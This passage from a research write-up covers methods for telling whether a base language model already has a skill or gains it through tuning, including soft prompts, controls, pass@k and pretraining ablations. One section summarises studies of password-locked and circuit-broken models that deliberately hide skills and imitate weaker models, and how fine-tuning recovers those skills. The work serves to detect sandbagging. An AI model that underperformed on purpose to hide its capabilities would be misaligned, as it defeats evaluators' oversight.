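However, experimenters also need to check whether full fine-tuning taught the missing skill. If it only improved the answer format, tuning a few parameters may recover 95% of the gap between the base and fully fine-tuned models without teaching the skill either.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures a model's distance from a behaviour as the smallest number of trained input vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold. Nordby prefers this to LoRA because changing the weights could introduce a new capability. But input vectors can store new information too, as the experiments on memorised text showed, so their number needs a limit.

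In Nordby's results, predicting ordinary text serves as a useful control. Pretraining had already optimised Pythia for this task, so a soft prompt should have had almost nothing to add, and even 64 vectors brought no real improvement. But when the task was to repeat one token, a single vector cut the loss of the 410-million-parameter Pythia from 19.8 to 0.16.

The same experiment shows that poor training can be mistaken for distance. With 16 vectors, this model had a loss of 1.40 for repeating a five-token string and only 0.56 for a nine-token one, although the shorter string should be easier. Nordby attributes this anomaly to unstable training and expects that better settings would have removed it. Researchers should therefore train each vector from several random starts and at several learning rates before they conclude that a base model needs a larger vector.

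Two controls can show what a vector of a given size can store. Researchers can train the vector on an arbitrary rule and hold back part of the key, as Gröger and colleagues did with their lookup table. They can also train a vector on answers shuffled among the questions. Any improvement from the shuffled answers must come from their format or style, so only the further improvement from correctly matched answers is evidence about the skill.

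Loss alone is an unreliable measure of success. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 of DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out data fell. They had presumably learned what such solutions look like without learning to solve the problems. A measure based on loss, such as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, could therefore indicate learning even when behaviour hasn't improved, unless it scores only the final answers.

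Keeping the examples fixed while changing the model is a good idea, since 29 solutions cannot teach much mathematics. But it doesn't fully isolate what the 32-billion-parameter model already knew, because larger models may also learn more from each example.

### Models that hide a known skill

Researchers can measure how often a method gets the wrong answer by testing it on models whose skills they chose. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They fine-tuned a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't, so they knew the model had the skill even when it performed poorly.

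A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the skill fully. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some with different passwords, which suggests that the training partly removed the model's tendency to underperform. Reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers could only grade the model's answers, not demonstrate good ones. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available.

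In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods. They also hid skills with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activations a skill relies on and is harder to undo than ordinary password-locking. Many methods recovered ordinary password-locked knowledge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and combining methods helped. On the more open-ended task of writing programs, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the skill from circuit-broken models.

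In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best overall, and giving the model examples or the start of an answer worked fairly well, but activation steering was not effective. This is direct evidence that steering can fail even when a model has the skill. A natural next step would be to train shift adapters on the same locked models, since these adapters bring out many behaviours that extracted vectors miss.

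Tests on locked models can show only how often a method misses a latent skill. To measure how often it wrongly reports one, researchers also need models that never had the skill. They could copy one base model, teach half the copies a new skill and then lock it, and train the other half to give similarly poor answers without ever teaching them the skill.

Suppose a trained vector produces the skill in 18 of 20 locked copies and in 6 of 20 untaught ones. Success is then three times as likely if the skill was already there (90% against 30%), which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Failure is seven times as likely if the skill was absent (70% against 10%), so a failure would be stronger evidence than a success. Finding these rates for an ordinary extracted vector would require the same kind of test.

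*Bits That Count* describes controlled experiments of this general kind, which link the amount of information needed in training to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. They support using the size of an addition as evidence. All such models are limited because researchers deliberately put the skill there. Password training also gives the model a switch for the skill, while a base model may have learned the parts of a skill without a switch that activates them together. A method that works on locked models could therefore fail on an ordinary base model.

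### Sampling the base model many times

The simplest way to look for a skill needs no vector. Researchers can sample many answers from the base model and check whether any of them is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@256 is 92%, so a skill that almost never appears in a single answer can be easy to find by sampling a few hundred.

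In 2025, Yue and colleagues used this measure to question what reinforcement learning adds to reasoning. Models trained with rewards for correct answers did better than their base models when k was small, but worse when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve.

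An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test 2% of the time, and training raises this rate to 90% for half the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Two replies in the same year disputed the conclusion. *ProRL*, from Nvidia, trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported gains even on some tasks where the base model failed regardless of the number of samples. Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k credits right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at large k.

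A high pass@k on short answers is weak evidence of a skill, because a model can get one by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would still have a pass@1000 of 63%. Picking the correct answer out of k samples can also add as many as log₂(k) bits of information per problem. With k = 1,000 that is about 10 bits, as much as the answer itself contains. One good proof or working program in a thousand samples is much better evidence of a skill.

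Failure is also ambiguous. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, only about one in 1,250 samples is fully correct. The model may be able to do every step and still have a pass@100 of only 8%. Reinforcement learning could then greatly improve the score by making each step slightly more reliable, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had created a skill.

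Pass@k also doesn't measure directions. It can show that a base model sometimes explains by analogy, but not whether the steering vector works through the same part of the network. It is most useful here as a first check, because if a behaviour appears in ordinary samples, no steering experiment is needed to show that the base model can produce it.

### Changing the pretraining data

The tests so far show what a base model has learned. To find out whether it learned this from instruction text, researchers would have to pretrain two models that differ only in the format of their training text, with the same architecture, number of tokens and learning rates. One model's pretraining text would include instructions and answers, and the other's would include the same facts rewritten as ordinary prose. For example, "What causes tides? Mainly the moon's gravity" would become "The moon's gravity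 is the main cause of tides". Without this rewriting, the two sets of text would differ in facts as well as format.

The rest of the text should date from before ChatGPT's release. Researchers would then tune both models on identical data and steer them before and after. The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Base model without instruction text | Base model with instruction text | Both models after tuning |
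|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text is enough | Vector works | Vector works about equally well | Little change |
| Instruction text connects the direction, at any stage | Vector fails | Vector works | Vector works in both |
| Only a separate tuning stage connects it | Vector fails | Vector fails | Vector works in both |

Models trained with, say, 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% instruction text would also test Xu's claim that steering improves gradually with exposure. At least two training runs at each level would show how much the results vary by chance.

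This is feasible for small models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 17 days, and eight would take just over two days. A model this small might not write good analogies, but it could probably show differences in simpler behaviours, such as the language or format of an answer.

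For larger models, researchers could instead start from a public checkpoint and run mid-training twice, once with the instruction data and once with prose in its place. The two runs would isolate the effect of the instruction data, which OLMo 2's published checkpoints can't do because mid-training also changed the rest of the data and the learning rate. Adding the finished model's vector to each intermediate checkpoint would also show when the later layers became able to use it.

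Comparing released model families can't replace this kind of experiment. Xu's seven pairs of models count as only three observations for this purpose, because models of different sizes in the same family come from largely the same pretraining recipe. Three observations can't separate the effect of instruction text from the effects of the families' many other differences. More sizes of Qwen would not help, and more families would introduce more differences whose effects nobody has measured. The developers also tuned their models differently, so even the gap between a base model and its tuned version isn't comparable across families.

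### A worked case: analogies in Gemma-2-9B

Explanation by analogy in Gemma-2-9B is a good test, because Xu found a large gap between the base and tuned models but could not tell what caused it. A fuller experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Have the base model continue 1,000 openings of textbook explanations, and count the analogies that fit their concept. If there are none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.
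2. Extract an analogy vector from each model and add both vectors to both models, at every layer and at several strengths. Measure the change in the margin between matched continuations.
3. Compare each vector with 20 random ones that cause the same KL divergence. A vector with no special effect would beat all 20 only about 5% of the time.
4. Train a vector in each model on 400 concepts and test it on 300 others. Repeat this with vectors rounded to fewer bits, and with analogies shuffled among the concepts.
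5. Train a vector of the same size on an arbitrary rule for analogies.

For the arbitrary rule, the first letter of the concept could determine the source of the analogy, such as kitchens for A and football for B. The key, which assigns one of eight sources to each of the 26 letters, has 78 bits. Leaving six letters out of training provides a check, because the vector should produce the right source for those letters only about one time in eight. Its accuracy on new concepts starting with the other 20 letters would show how much of an arbitrary key it can store and use.

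Researchers should decide before they start what counts as a vector working. One reasonable standard is that it changes the margin at least half as much as the tuned model's own vector does in the tuned model. In the table, "works" also means that the vector has a larger effect than random vectors and leaves the text coherent.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The base model's own vector works in the base model, and its analogies fit new concepts | Tuning exposed the behaviour: direction, connection and skill were all there |
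| The tuned vector works in the base model, but the base vector works in neither | Tuning created or improved the representation, and the later layers could already use it |
| The base vector works only in the tuned model, and the tuned vector fails in the base model | Tuning created the connection from this direction |
| Both extracted vectors fail in the base model, but a small trained vector produces fitting analogies for new concepts | The base model had the skill, though not through the extracted directions |
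| Trained vectors make the base model write "imagine" or "like", but the analogies don't fit | The base model had the style, and tuning probably added skill |
| Even large trained vectors fail, and LoRA succeeds only with a large addition | Tuning probably created the skill |
| A French vector fails in the base model too | No verdict: the method doesn't work on this model |

These experiments could show both that the base vector works only in the tuned model and that a trained vector brings out good analogies in the base model. Tuning would then have both created a connection and exposed a skill.

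A mixed result could also depend on steering strength. If the base model responds to the vector only within a narrower range of strengths than the tuned model does, a coarse search could miss that range and wrongly suggest that the vector has no effect on the base model. Increasing the strength in small steps until the text becomes incoherent would avoid this mistake.

Even a clear result would apply only to this model as Google DeepMind released it. If the base model had the whole behaviour, it might have learned that behaviour from ordinary explanations, from instruction text in its pretraining data, or by distillation from a larger model. Only new pretraining runs that vary one of these sources at a time could distinguish between them.
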